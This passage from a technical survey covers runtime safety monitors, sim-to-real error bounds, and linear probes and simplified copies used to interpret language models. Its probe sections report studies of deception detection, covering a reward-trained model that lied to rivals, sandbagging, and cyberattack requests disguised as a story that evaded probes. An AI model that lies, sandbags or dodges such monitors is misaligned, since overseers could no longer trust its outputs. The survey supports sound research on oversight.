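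A ModelPlex monitor is a formula about real numbers, but a computer runs machine code and rounds numbers. *VeriPhy* (Bohrer, Tan and colleagues, 2018) presents a chain of tools that turns a verified model into a program for an actual processor and proves that each translation preserves safety.

The model allows a range of actions, but a program has to pick one. VeriPhy lets an unverified controller pick, and substitutes the fallback if the choice fails the controller monitor. To deal with rounding, the program stores a lower and an upper limit for each quantity as 32-bit integers. A condition can then be true, false or unknown, and the program treats "unknown" as a failure. A compiler that has been proved correct produces the machine code. To handle differences between the equations and the physical world, VeriPhy relies on a monitor that checks the measurements.

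If the controller makes a bad choice, the fallback is provably safe, but if the physical world violates the model, the proof no longer applies, and the program reports an error and leaves the control loop. Bohrer and colleagues list what users still have to trust, including the cores of two theorem provers, the software that solves arithmetic problems, and the separation of the untrusted controller's memory from the monitor's. The final theorem also assumes that the sensors and motors work as specified.

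They tried the result on a small wheeled robot with a top speed of 25 cm/s and a control cycle of up to 220 milliseconds. The robot can cover 5.5 cm in one cycle, so the model lets it drive only if the nearest obstacle is at least that far away. In one test, a faulty controller sped up near the obstacle. The fallback took over about 4.6 cm from the obstacle, and the robot stopped about 2.6 cm from it.

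The proof alone would not have ensured this. In the model the robot stops instantly, but the real one needs about 2.5 cm to stop from top speed, so the researchers allowed for that in the measured distance. The distance sensor can be wrong by 3 cm in either direction, and it detects only about 94% of obstacles at its typical indoor range of two metres. The researchers chose a safety margin of about 3 cm to cover errors in sensing and movement. Their confidence in these allowances comes from measurements of the robot, the kind of evidence Barwise had in mind.

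### Estimating the gap from data

A prediction monitor needs a bound on how far the machine can deviate from the model. Sangeerth and Jagtap (2025), in *Quantification of Sim2Real Gap via Neural Simulation Gap Function*, propose a way to calculate this bound from data. They compare a simple mathematical model with a detailed simulator and look for a function γ that is never smaller than the difference between the two predictions of the next state.

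They run both from a grid of starting states and control inputs, and train a small neural network to output a number at least as large as the difference at every grid point. They then extend the bound to the points in between. Suppose that every state is within a distance r of a sampled state, and every input within s of a sampled input. The argument has four steps:

1. Take any state and input, and find the nearest sample.
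2. The difference here exceeds the difference at the sample by at most L₁r + L₂s, where L₁ and L₂ limit how steeply the difference can change with the state and the input.
3. The difference at the sample is at most the network's output there, because the training enforced this.
4. The network's output at the sample exceeds its output here by at most K√(r² + s²), where K limits how steeply the network can change.

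At every point, therefore, the difference is at most

γ + K√(r² + s²) + L₁r + L₂s

where γ is now the output of the trained network.

The second step assumes that the difference between model and simulator is smooth, in the sense of being Lipschitz continuous with known constants. Suppose the difference is 0.01 at two samples that are 0.02 apart. Halfway between them, it can be at most 0.02 if L₁ is 1, but it could be as large as 0.51 if L₁ is 50. Sangeerth and Jagtap can calculate K from the network's weights, but they must estimate L₁ and L₂ from a finite set of data. A narrow spike between the samples would affect neither the training nor the estimate. Paulson's exploding car is an extreme example of a system that violates the smoothness assumption. The bound is guaranteed if the constants are right, which the data can make plausible but can't prove.

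Their first case study is a robot whose wheels let it move in any direction. The sampling distances were 0.01 for states and 0.014 for inputs, K was 10, and L₁ and L₂ were about 1. Collecting the data and training took about a day and a half. For movement along one axis, the trained network's output was at most 0.11 at the samples. By these figures, the correction for unseen points is about 0.20, of which 0.17 comes from the network's steepness. This is large for a robot that moves at most 0.3 along each axis in one step. A constant bound of about 0.13 would have been tighter everywhere, because the difference never exceeds 0.11 at the samples and a constant has no steepness to correct for.

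The bound was still useful for designing a controller. A controller designed for the simple model alone drove the simulated robot into an obstacle. When Sangeerth and Jagtap treated the gap as a disturbance at every step and designed a new controller, the robot avoided the obstacles and reached its target. Similarly, a simulated pendulum left its required range of angles under a controller designed for the simple model alone, but stayed within it under one that accounted for the gap.

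Both case studies ended in a simulator, however. For a physical robot the error has two parts:

|robot − model| ≤ |robot − simulator| + |simulator − model|

The method bounds only the last term. Sangeerth and Jagtap argue that modern simulators closely resemble reality, and they leave tests on real machines to future work. If the simulator has the wrong friction, more simulated data will make the bound more precise without revealing the mistake. This is Smith's objection to simulation. In principle, engineers could collect the data from the robot itself, but they would have to start it in thousands of different states and allow for measurement errors.

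### Assumptions that let a faulty controller pass

A model can also contain assumptions that make a safety proof too easy. *On proving that an unsafe controller is not proven safe* (Selvaraj, Krook and colleagues, 2024) studies two such mistakes in models of automated driving. The researchers work at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden and at Zenseact, which develops driving software.

In their models, the surroundings act first, then the car's other software, then the safety controller, and finally the car moves. This cycle can repeat any number of times. Some assumptions about the surroundings are necessary, because no controller can avoid an obstacle that suddenly appears right in front of the car. The logic expresses each assumption as a test and discards any run of the model that fails it, so the proof covers only the remaining runs.

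One mistake is to make an assumption about the environment depend on what the controller does. Suppose a car travels at 20 m/s and can brake at 8 m/s², so it needs 25 metres to stop. A reasonable assumption is that obstacles appear at least 25 metres ahead. A designer might instead write that obstacles appear far enough ahead for the car to avoid them *with the acceleration it has chosen*. This second assumption discards every run in which the car fails to brake and hits something, so a controller that never brakes passes verification.

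The other mistake is to assume so much that the controller never has to do anything. If the assumptions about the rest of the car allow only braking, the proof succeeds whatever the controller does. In the worst case, the assumptions contradict one another and the model has no runs. The statement "every run is safe" is then vacuously true, and the theorem prover correctly accepts it.

Selvaraj and colleagues prove two theorems that give conditions under which neither mistake can cause a faulty controller to pass. The conditions relate the model's assumptions to the loop invariant, a statement that is true at the start and remains true after every cycle. The researchers checked that the conditions worked as intended on a faulty and a correct driving controller, and also applied them to published models of the European Train Control System. The conditions can't show that obstacles on real roads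 appear at least 25 metres ahead. Someone would have to observe traffic to find that out.

A runtime monitor would catch one of the two mistakes much sooner than the other. No measurement can fit a model that has no runs, so the monitor would raise an alarm as soon as someone switched the car on. If obstacles in the model always keep out of the way, the measurements might fit for months, until a real obstacle stayed where it was and the car no longer had room to brake.

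## Linear probes as readings of a network's internal state

Anyone with a copy of a neural network has an exact description of it, including every weight, which nobody has for a car on a road. Researchers can record every activation and repeat any computation, but they lack a translation from those numbers into concepts such as "this statement is false". A linear probe is a guess at one small part of that translation, and the guess can be wrong even when the probe's error is low.

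### Formula and training

Let h₁ to h_d be the activations at one layer for one input. A probe for a yes-or-no concept computes a score s and converts it into a probability p:

s = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w_d h_d + b

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

People first label a set of examples with y = 1 where the concept is present and y = 0 where it is absent. The training procedure then adjusts the weights w and the constant b, but not the network, to minimise

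−Σ [y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)] + λ|w|²

The sum grows when the probe gives a high probability to the wrong answer. The last term is an optional penalty on large weights. To predict a quantity such as a year of birth, researchers skip the probability and minimise the squared error of s.

A language model produces one set of activations for every token, which is a word or part of a word. A probe for a whole text therefore needs a rule for combining tokens, and the simplest is to average their scores. Using the probe as an alarm also requires choosing a threshold for the score.

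Because results depend on the threshold, researchers often report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) instead. It is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. A perfect ranking gives 1, guessing gives 0.5, and a ranking with every pair in the wrong order gives 0.

A probe with a high AUROC can still make many mistakes. Suppose scores for honest and deceptive responses follow normal distributions with the same spread, and the threshold flags 1% of honest responses. A probe with an AUROC of 0.999 then catches 98% of deceptive responses, but one with 0.96 catches only 56%. If one response in a thousand is deceptive, about 5% of the second probe's alarms are correct.

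### Decoding, representing and using a concept

A low error can tempt people into any of three claims, each of which needs more evidence than the one before:

- *A linear probe can decode the concept.* Low error on held-out examples is enough.
- *The network represents the concept.* The probe must be picking up the concept itself, not something that happened to accompany it in the data, and the probe must not have done the work alone. Evidence comes from control tasks and from examples in which the concept and its usual companions come apart.
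- *The network uses the concept.* Researchers have to change the activations along the probe's direction and check that the output changes as it would if the concept had changed.

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) requires evidence that a model uses a concept before saying that the model encodes it. Many probes with different directions can reach the same accuracy, so accuracy alone does not show which of those directions, if any, the network uses.

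Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, show how far the information a probe can decode may differ from what the model uses. They trained probes to predict people's birth years from the activations of Llama-2-7B, a language model from Meta, as it read their names. One probe simply minimised squared error, and the other had a penalty on its weights. To test whether the model used a probe's direction, they took the component along that direction from one person's activations and swapped it into another's. If it did, the decade the model predicted should have moved towards the first person's.

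The unpenalised probe fitted the data better, with an error of 0.07 against the penalised probe's 0.25, but swapping along its direction left the mean squared error between the model's predicted decade and the target at 13.7, the same as with no swap. Swapping along the penalised probe's direction reduced this error to 7.1, and a direct search for the most effective direction reduced it to 6.4. Emneby and colleagues chose the strength of the penalty by its result on this test, which somewhat favours the penalised probe, but they chose from only about a dozen strengths.

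The cause is visible in the formula for the weight on each principal direction, which is one of a set of directions along which the activations vary independently:

w = C / (V + λ/n)

Here V is the variance of the activations along that direction, C is their covariance with the concept, and n is the number of examples. Suppose one direction has V = 1 and C = 0.5, and the activations barely vary along another, with V = 0.0001 and C = 0.001. Without a penalty, the weights are 0.5 and 10, so the probe points almost entirely along the second direction. With a penalty of λ/n = 0.01, the weights are about 0.5 and 0.1.

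Testing on held-out data would have revealed a problem with the unpenalised probe in the Llama experiment, because its error rose from 0.05 to 0.38 on new examples. In a second experiment, on a small transformer (the type of network behind most language models), the unpenalised probe was about ten times as accurate as the penalised one on held-out data, yet it had virtually no effect on the output. Held-out testing would not have revealed that problem.

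Even a direction that affects behaviour may contain much that the network does not use. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) examined a truth probe on Google's Gemma-2-9B while the model was instructed to answer falsely. The study split the activations into about 16,000 simpler features and ranked them by how closely they matched the probe and by how strongly they affected the model's answer. Only 11% to 14% of the top features appeared on both lists. Removing 16 shared features changed 13% of the answers, compared with 6% for 16 features that ranked high only for matching the probe and 1% for random ones. On held-out statements, with slightly larger sets, the figures were 12%, 8.5% and 1%, so the features that ranked high only for matching the probe still had some effect.

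### Why the probe is linear

One reason to use linear probes is that they take little compute. Training one is a convex problem, and a trained probe reuses activations the network has already computed. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) put the cost of their probes at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost of using a language model for the same monitoring.

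The other reason is that a more powerful classifier might learn the concept by itself, as it could from the raw text. A linear probe can only add up weighted activations, so if it succeeds, the network has probably already done most of the computation needed to make the concept easy to read.

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) gives a way to measure how much a probe can do by itself. Hewitt and Liang studied probes that read parts of speech, such as noun or verb, from ELMo, an early language model. For comparison, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag from the same list of 45 and kept it the same in every sentence. No rule of English predicts these tags, so a probe can only memorise them word by word. Hewitt and Liang define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the parts of speech minus its accuracy on the random tags.

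| Probe | Parts of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Small neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are equally accurate on the grammar task, but the large one is nearly as accurate on the nonsense task, so its 97.3% on grammar is weak evidence about ELMo. The linear probe also memorised a good deal. Ranking layers by selectivity can reverse their ranking by accuracy. Probes on ELMo's first layer were slightly more accurate than those on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but those on the second were more selective (31.4 against 26.0), possibly because the identity of each word is easier to read from the first layer.

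That explanation points to a weakness of control tasks. If word identity is easy to read from a layer, the layer itself helps the probe predict the random tags, so the control score no longer measures the probe alone. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports this problem with a method that had looked the most selective in other tests. The method reached 74% on random tags, so control tasks would have ranked it the least selective. The paper questions the assumption that performance on random labels is due entirely to the probe.

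Researchers still use control tasks but now design them to test a specific alternative explanation for a probe's score. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether a hidden state from a model's step-by-step reasoning would help when patched in elsewhere. Early states help more often than late ones, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. To control for this, the paper shuffled the labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes beat their controls, by an average of 0.28 AUROC on one model and 0.26 on another.

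### What happens without the restriction

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that testing whether a network uses a concept does not remove the need for simple probes, because a probe that merely memorises can still control the network.

Causal abstraction is a way of testing whether a network carries out a particular algorithm. For example, a network might receive two pairs of items and return true if the items match in both pairs or in neither. A researcher may suspect that it first computes whether the first pair match and stores the result. To find where, the researcher trains an alignment map, an invertible function that rewrites a layer's activations in new coordinates, a few of which should hold that result. The researcher then runs the network on two inputs, replaces those coordinates in one run with their values from the other, and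 checks whether the output is what the algorithm would give after the same replacement. Most researchers use a linear map, in effect a rotation, though the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require it.

The theorem states that if any invertible map is allowed, a perfect one exists for every algorithm and every network that meet five conditions:

1. The possible inputs are countable, as all finite texts are.
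2. No two inputs produce the same activations at any layer.
3. At every layer, each possible output has some pattern of activations that produces it.
4. The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's steps.
5. The network gives the right answers on the task.

Roughly, the second condition lets the map identify the input from the activations and compute the algorithm's variables from it. After a swap, the map can send the new coordinates to an activation pattern that makes the network output whatever the algorithm would. The third condition guarantees that such a pattern exists. The map therefore carries out the algorithm, and the network only has to turn the resulting pattern into an output.

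The theorem does not establish whether anyone could find such a map, so Sutter and colleagues tried to find one. On the matching task, a flexible non-linear map gave the right result for over 80% of swaps in an untrained network with random weights. They also tested Pythia language models on sentences in which one person gives something to another and the model must name the recipient. For the 410-million-parameter model, a non-linear map was nearly perfect before training and throughout it, although the model only started to learn the task after about 3,000 steps. These experiments go further than the theorem, which does not cover untrained networks because they fail its fifth condition.

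Requiring the non-linear maps to generalise is a partial defence. It would have exposed them, because they failed when the test sentences used names absent from the training sentences. But the same maps had worked on new sentences with familiar names, and a researcher may not know in advance which kind of novelty to test.

Given this result, the map needs some limit, because if every algorithm matches every network, finding a match tells us nothing about the network. This is a reason for restricting the map other than convenience, which explains why people first adopted linearity but would not justify it on Mäki's view of tractability assumptions. Limiting the map's size might work as well as requiring it to be linear, and Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow.

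The test needs a restriction on the maps, but that does not show that networks store concepts linearly. In the Pythia experiments, the linear maps improved roughly in step with the model's own ability, which makes them look more trustworthy. Sutter and colleagues share that intuition but say they cannot justify it formally. Linear maps also sometimes did better than the model itself, which suggests that they too can learn part of the task.

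### Do networks store concepts as directions?

The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that networks represent features as directions. Its strong form covers every feature a network uses, and its weak form covers some of them. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) counted 447 papers that used the term in 2025, up from two in 2022. Many of these papers assume the hypothesis to justify using linear tools. Lee and colleagues think that counterexamples refute the strong form and that the weak form is so loose it can hardly be wrong. They argue that a claim of linearity is well defined only for a stated model, layer, concept and dataset.

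Counterexamples include small recurrent networks that store a token's position in concentric, onion-like layers, and larger language models that place the days of the week around a circle and numbers along a spiral. A linear probe can miss information stored in a circle. A straight line can separate Saturday and Sunday from the other days because they are neighbours, but it cannot separate Monday, Wednesday and Friday from the rest. If a clinic opened on only those three days, a linear probe for "the clinic is open" would fail in the plane of the circle, even though position in that plane identifies the day exactly.

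Whether a circle counts against the hypothesis depends on the definition. Lee and colleagues list it as non-linear, but *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) treats such features as linear but multidimensional. It adds that nobody then knew of a pretrained large language model that stored a causal variable non-linearly. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) argues that adding feature directions together can by itself produce much of this geometry. It also notes that researchers have not agreed on how to define the hypothesis.

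A failed probe may also mean that the researcher probed for the wrong concept. Lee and colleagues describe a network trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes for whether a square held a black or a white piece reached only 62% to 75% accuracy, which seemed to show that the network stored this information non-linearly. Linear probes for whether the piece belonged to the player about to move reached 99%. A piece's colour depends on both whether it belongs to that player and whose turn it is, and no weighted sum of the two gives the right colour in all four combinations.

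Theory doesn't settle the matter yet. Lee and colleagues point out that the best-known proofs that training encourages linear structure apply only to the last layer. Most safety probes read from middle layers. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) offers a broader explanation based on architectural constraints.

### New texts, longer texts and new models

Abate and colleagues could bound a surrogate's error at every point because they had the equation it replaced. No equation defines "deceptive", so a probe's error is always an average over labelled examples, and we can only learn whether that average holds on other data by testing the probe there.

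Goldowsky-Dill et al. (2025) trained probes on pairs of honest and deceptive instructions and tested them on strategic deception that the training data did not include. Jayabahu reports in *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) that the probes' AUROC was 0.96 to 0.999, close to the maximum of 1.

*Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (Yoo and Skapars, 2026) used four datasets from that work but trained probes on only one, a collection of role-played deception. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the AUROC was 0.874 for one set of insider-trading scenarios, 0.706 for another, and 0.606 for sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability. Probes trained on the target datasets reached 0.87 to 0.95, so the activations did contain the information needed to detect deception.

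The role-play data could even have produced a good probe. When Yoo and Skapars reduced the activations to between 8 and 15 principal components, probes trained on the same examples scored about 0.93 on the harder insider-trading set and 0.83 on sandbagging. But choosing the components required labelled target examples. When a language model chose them from descriptions instead, the scores fell to 0.881 and 0.662.

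Prompt length caused a more severe failure at Google DeepMind, where Kramár and colleagues built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. They trained the probes mostly on short prompts, then tested them on prompts in which large amounts of ordinary code surrounded the harmful request.

| Probe | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | False alarms on ordinary long prompts |
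|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, average over tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Linear, highest moving average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| Attention, highest average over 10 tokens | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention, trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |

Averaging explains the first row. Suppose the 200 tokens of a harmful request score 5 each and harmless tokens score −1. In a prompt of 1,000 tokens, the average is 0.2, just above a threshold of zero. In a prompt of a million tokens, it is −0.999, so the probe can miss the request even if the network represents cyberattacks in the same way.

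Taking the highest moving average instead catches the attacks, but a million tokens also give the probe many chances to raise a false alarm. The attention probes weight some tokens more than others and first pass the activations through a small neural network, so they are less simple than a linear probe. Training on long prompts also worked, but took 22 times the resources. None of these changes made the probes robust against deliberate evasion. The third probe in the table, which Kramár and colleagues selected for further work, missed 42% of attacks that another model had disguised as part of a story.

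Replacing the network affected probe performance less. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes on four base models to detect unsafe requests, then applied them unchanged to the models' successors. Some successors were distilled models, trained on a stronger model's written reasoning. Distillation rotated the direction pointing from safe to unsafe prompts by 30 to 35 degrees, but the probes' AUROC changed by only −0.011 to +0.010.

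A rotation of 30 degrees would by itself leave cos 30°, or 87%, of the separation between the two groups, which would lower an AUROC of 0.93 only to about 0.90. The probes kept 88% to 98%, probably because some of the rotation was in directions the probes give no weight.

The probes' scores fell more on new prompts than on new models. On the original test set, which uses alarming words in both safe and unsafe requests, the four base-model probes scored 0.88 to 0.93 and the best text-only classifier scored 0.73. On prompts from another benchmark, the probes scored 0.67 to 0.84 and the text classifier 0.64. A threshold that Tsatsos set to catch 90% of unsafe prompts in the first set caught only 19% to 34% of those in the second.

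### When two concepts coincide in training

Some of these failures may occur because two concepts always agree in the training data, so the labels cannot determine which of them the probe detects.

Suppose a layer has only two activations, t and 3c, where t is 1 if a statement is true and −1 if it is false. The value of c is 1 if the model must answer "true" to comply with its instructions and −1 if it must answer "false". Throughout training the instructions require honesty, so t = c, and the only activations that occur are (1, 3) and (−1, −3). The probe has to output t.

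Any weights with w₁ + 3w₂ = 1 fit the training data perfectly. Standard least-squares software picks the solution with the smallest weights, called the minimum-norm solution, which is (0.1, 0.3). The probe's score is therefore

0.1 × t + 0.3 × 3c = 0.1t + 0.9c

Now someone instructs the model to lie, so that c = −t. The score becomes −0.8t, which always has the wrong sign. Accuracy and AUROC are both 0%, although the weights (1, 0) would have been right in every case. Held-out examples from honest contexts would not have revealed the problem, because t and c agree there too.

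A penalty on the weights, which helped Emneby and colleagues, doesn't help here. It leads to the same direction, because the larger activation can produce the same output with a smaller weight. Training on examples in which t and c differ does help. Without a penalty, one such example is enough in this noise-free case. If training minimises the mean squared error plus 0.1|w|², just over 2% of the examples must differ. With the same penalty and only 1%, the probe is 99% accurate on its own training data but wrong on every example where truth and compliance differ.

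Jayabahu produced nearly the same result in a real language model. In a simple game, the prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1, which the model should report truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. With allies, the truth and the prescribed answer are identical, which Jayabahu calls perfect aliasing. A version of Gemma-2-9B trained by reward lied to rivals every time. A truth probe trained only on conversations with allies had an AUROC of 0.006 on conversations with rivals, while one trained on both kinds scored 1.000 on the same activations. Anyone who saw only the 0.006 might have concluded that the model had learned to hide the truth.

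The second probe also had about twice as many training examples, so the comparison does not show how much of the improvement came from separating the two concepts. Since the prompt states the bit, the probe may just be reading a stored copy. In a harder version, a model instructed to deceive had to infer the bit by comparing two quantities. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation was at chance up to layer 16 and reached 1.000 in later layers, which is evidence against simple copying. These results do not show that the model uses the direction, and pushing the reward-trained model's activations along it made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful.

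Aliasing doesn't determine whether a probe will do well or badly. In two other models, which gave rivals the same answer regardless of the bit, probes trained only on allies scored 0.815 and 0.969. In another experiment, two probes for the same Llama model were both 100% accurate on held-out conversations with allies, but scored 0.080 and 0.986 on the same conversations with rivals instead.

The 2025 deception probes have a milder form of the problem, because their labels record which instruction the model received rather than whether it lied. If the model lies in 5% of cases under the honest instruction and 60% under the deceptive one, and both instructions are equally common, the label matches the behaviour 77.5% of the time. Jayabahu does not claim that aliasing explains the failures other researchers have reported. The remedy also requires labelled examples of the model deceiving someone,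 which a company may not have if it has never caught its model lying.

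## Simplified copies of a neural network

A probe can find a concept in a network without showing how the network computes anything with it. To study the computation, researchers often build a replacement model, a copy of the network with some parts replaced by simpler ones that people can interpret. They explain how the copy works and hope that the explanation is also true of the original network. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) points out that many published interpretations of language models are really interpretations of such copies.

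Unlike a probe, a copy produces its own outputs, so researchers can run it and the network on the same inputs and count how often their outputs match. But a copy may get the right answers by a different method, and then give wrong ones on inputs where the two methods produce different results.

### How to simplify a transformer

A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each token and updates it layer by layer. In each layer, an attention step first moves information between tokens. It computes two more lists for each token, a query and a key. The better one token's query matches another's key, the more information moves from the second token to the first. Then a small network called a multilayer perceptron, or MLP, processes each token separately.

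One way to simplify attention is projection, which keeps only the few directions in which the keys and queries vary most. Singular value decomposition (SVD) finds these directions. Another way is clustering, which sorts the keys and queries into groups and replaces each one with the centre of its group.

MLPs are harder to interpret, because many of their neurons respond to several unrelated things. A transcoder replaces an MLP with a wider network in which only a few units are active at a time:

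MLP(h) ≈ D × φ(E × h + b) + c

Here h is the MLP's input. The matrix E and the constants b turn it into a long list of features, φ sets most of them to zero, and D and c turn the remaining ones into an output. Gemma 3 4B, a language model from Google, has 10,240 neurons in each MLP. One transcoder for a layer of this model has about 262,000 features, with an average of 47 active per token. Researchers, or more often another language model, label each feature by looking at the texts that activate it. A sparse autoencoder has the same design, but it is trained to reproduce the activations it receives instead of the MLP's output.

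### Reconstruction and replacement

Researchers judge a copy of a layer by reconstruction, which is how closely its output matches the layer's, and by replacement, which is how closely the whole model's predictions match the original's when the copy is in place. The usual measure of reconstruction is the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), which is 0 for a perfect copy and 1 for one that always predicts the average output. The usual measure of replacement is the KL divergence, Σ p log(p/q), where p and q are the next-token probabilities of the original model and the model with the copy. It is 0 if the probabilities are identical.

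A copy can have a low FVU but a high KL divergence, or the reverse. Suppose a layer outputs two numbers. The first has a variance of 100, but later layers don't use it. The second is 1 or −1, and its sign determines whether the network answers "yes" or "no", with 99% confidence. A copy that gets the first number right and always sets the second to 0 has an FVU of 1/101, or about 1%, but it gives "yes" and "no" equal probability, for a KL divergence of 0.64. A copy that gets the second number right and always sets the first to 0 has an FVU of about 99% and a KL divergence of 0.

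*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, October 2026) found a milder version of this in real models. It compared transcoders with sparsified layers, which keep only the few dozen most active neurons for each token and set the rest to zero. On Gemma 3 4B, the sparsified layers alone did poorly on both measures, with an FVU above 1. Training a linear correction to each layer's output brought the KL divergence below that of the transcoders, but the FVU remained much higher than theirs. Further corrections lowered the FVU but not the KL divergence. The same pattern appeared in other models, and the paper concluded that some of what transcoders capture does not affect the model's behaviour.

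Part of the sparsified layers' lead may come from training, since the correction was trained partly on KL divergence, while transcoders usually learn from reconstruction error alone. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) raises this concern about its own comparison with transcoders, so it retrains the transcoders to match the model's final output. Still, a linear correction can only recombine the information in the remaining neurons, so those neurons must hold most of what the later layers need.

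Shabalin and Piotrowski also checked whether a transcoder responds to small changes in its input as the MLP does. They compared the two Jacobians, which list how strongly each output responds to a small change in each input, on a scale where 1 means the same pattern and 0 means no relation. At one layer of Gemma 3 4B, the transcoder scored about 0.3. Roughly 9% of its features each closely matched a single neuron, and these features alone scored about the same as the whole transcoder. All the other features together scored about 0.05.

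These results support the earlier finding by Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, that MLP neurons can be as sparse a set of building blocks as the features of sparse autoencoders. But transcoders find some concepts that single neurons miss. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for features that detect particular word pairs, such as "social security". The text that most strongly activated the best transcoder feature contained the pair for 76% of 1,500 pairs, compared with close to zero for neurons.

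### Replacing every layer at once

Replacing every layer with a simplified copy is a harder test than replacing one, because each simplified layer receives the errors of the ones before it. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* distinguishes three tests: replacing a single layer, replacing every layer but giving each the original model's activations as input, and replacing every layer and letting errors pass from one to the next. A perfect copy would score about the same on all three, so a large difference between the scores is a sign of a poor copy.

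*DifFRACT* (2026) reports the hardest of these tests on an image generator, with transcoders replacing all 32 MLPs under study. In side-by-side pictures for ten prompts, the copy kept the original's overall composition, object placement and style, and differed mainly in textures, small objects and sharp edges. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports that a copy of a 0.6-billion-parameter language model chose the same most likely next token as the original in 98.7% of cases on the study's own prompts. If that rate held independently at every step, the two would agree on all of a 200-token answer only about 7% of the time.

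### Why a small error does not bound the explanation

*FACE* (2025), which studies image classifiers, argues that a tiny reconstruction error in the activations does not by itself limit the change in the model's prediction. We could bound the change if we also knew how much the later layers can amplify the error. A small KL divergence between the original and simplified models' output probabilities does limit the change, because the total variation distance between two sets of probabilities is at most √(KL/2). With a KL divergence of 0.02, no answer's probability can differ by more than 0.1. This limit holds only for inputs on which someone has measured the divergence, and it doesn't show that the two models reach their answers for the same reasons.

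A copy that matches the network exactly on the data can still give the wrong explanation. Suppose a layer outputs 6 whenever a text mentions a doctor in a hospital. One copy has a single feature for "doctor in a hospital" that adds 6. Another has a feature for "doctor" that adds 4 and one for "hospital" that adds 2. If doctors and hospitals always appear together in the data, both copies match the layer there, but they explain its output differently. Given a text about a doctor on a ship, the first copy would output 0 and the second would output 4.

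Real copies do disagree in this way. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random starting weights. Each transcoder had a million features, but only about 22,000 features in one had a close match in the other, and these accounted for 14% of all activity. The layer has 20,480 neurons if one counts positive and negative activations separately, which is about the number of features the transcoders reliably found. Good scores on the usual tests do not rule the problem out. According to a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, sparse autoencoders whose directions barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained ones on several evaluations.

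Explanations can also change when the input is reworded without changing its meaning. Ladner and Althoff give the example of a request about cultivating a pathogen. After they replaced a word with a synonym, the strongest features described workplace culture, and an auditor who relied on them would have let the request through. For a sparse autoencoder on GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, about 11 of the 20 strongest features survived a single synonym replacement and 5 survived a full rephrasing, on average across layers. For a transcoder on the same model, the figures were about 18 and 14. Some of this instability comes from GPT-2 itself, which changed its predicted next word for 21% of the single-synonym replacements.

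### A copy that fails where the original succeeds

Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, tested whether simplified copies that match a network on familiar inputs also match it on new ones. They used sequences of brackets so that they could control exactly what was new. The sequences have 20 types of bracket, nested up to ten deep, and every opening bracket must have a matching closing one. The network reads a sequence and predicts closing brackets, which requires finding the most recent unmatched opening bracket, which may be far back.

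They trained small transformers on 200,000 sequences. Each had two layers, with one attention head (a single set of queries and keys) per layer. They then built test sets of 20,000 sequences each:

- *Seen structures* have the same pattern of opening and closing as a training sequence, but with different types of bracket. For example, ([]) and {()} have the same structure.
- *Unseen structures* have patterns that did not occur in training. Friedman and colleagues split these into sequences of up to 32 brackets and longer ones.
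- *Unseen depths* have deeper nesting than any training sequence, up to 20 levels.

They measured accuracy only on closing brackets at least ten positions away from the opening brackets they match. The networks were perfect on seen structures, nearly perfect on unseen ones and about 75% accurate at unseen depths. The networks' method resembled an algorithm that people had already written for the task. The first layer computes how deeply each bracket is nested, and the second uses the depth to find the unmatched bracket.

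Friedman and colleagues made a copy of the network with simplified attention in the second layer. They collected that layer's keys and queries on 1,000 training sequences and projected them onto the directions in which they varied most. Four dimensions were enough for the copy to make nearly the same predictions as the network on structures seen in training. On unseen structures, the network was still almost perfect, but the copy's predictions differed considerably from it. Clustering the keys and queries gave a similar result.

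The directions with the most variation seem to capture coarse facts, such as whether a bracket is at an odd or an even depth, which are often enough for familiar sequences. Projection removes finer distinctions because they account for little of the variation in the training data, but the network relies on them for new sequences. Even with eight dimensions, the copy did poorly at depths 11 and 12, where the network usually succeeded. Someone who had studied only the copy would have wrongly concluded that the network could not generalise.

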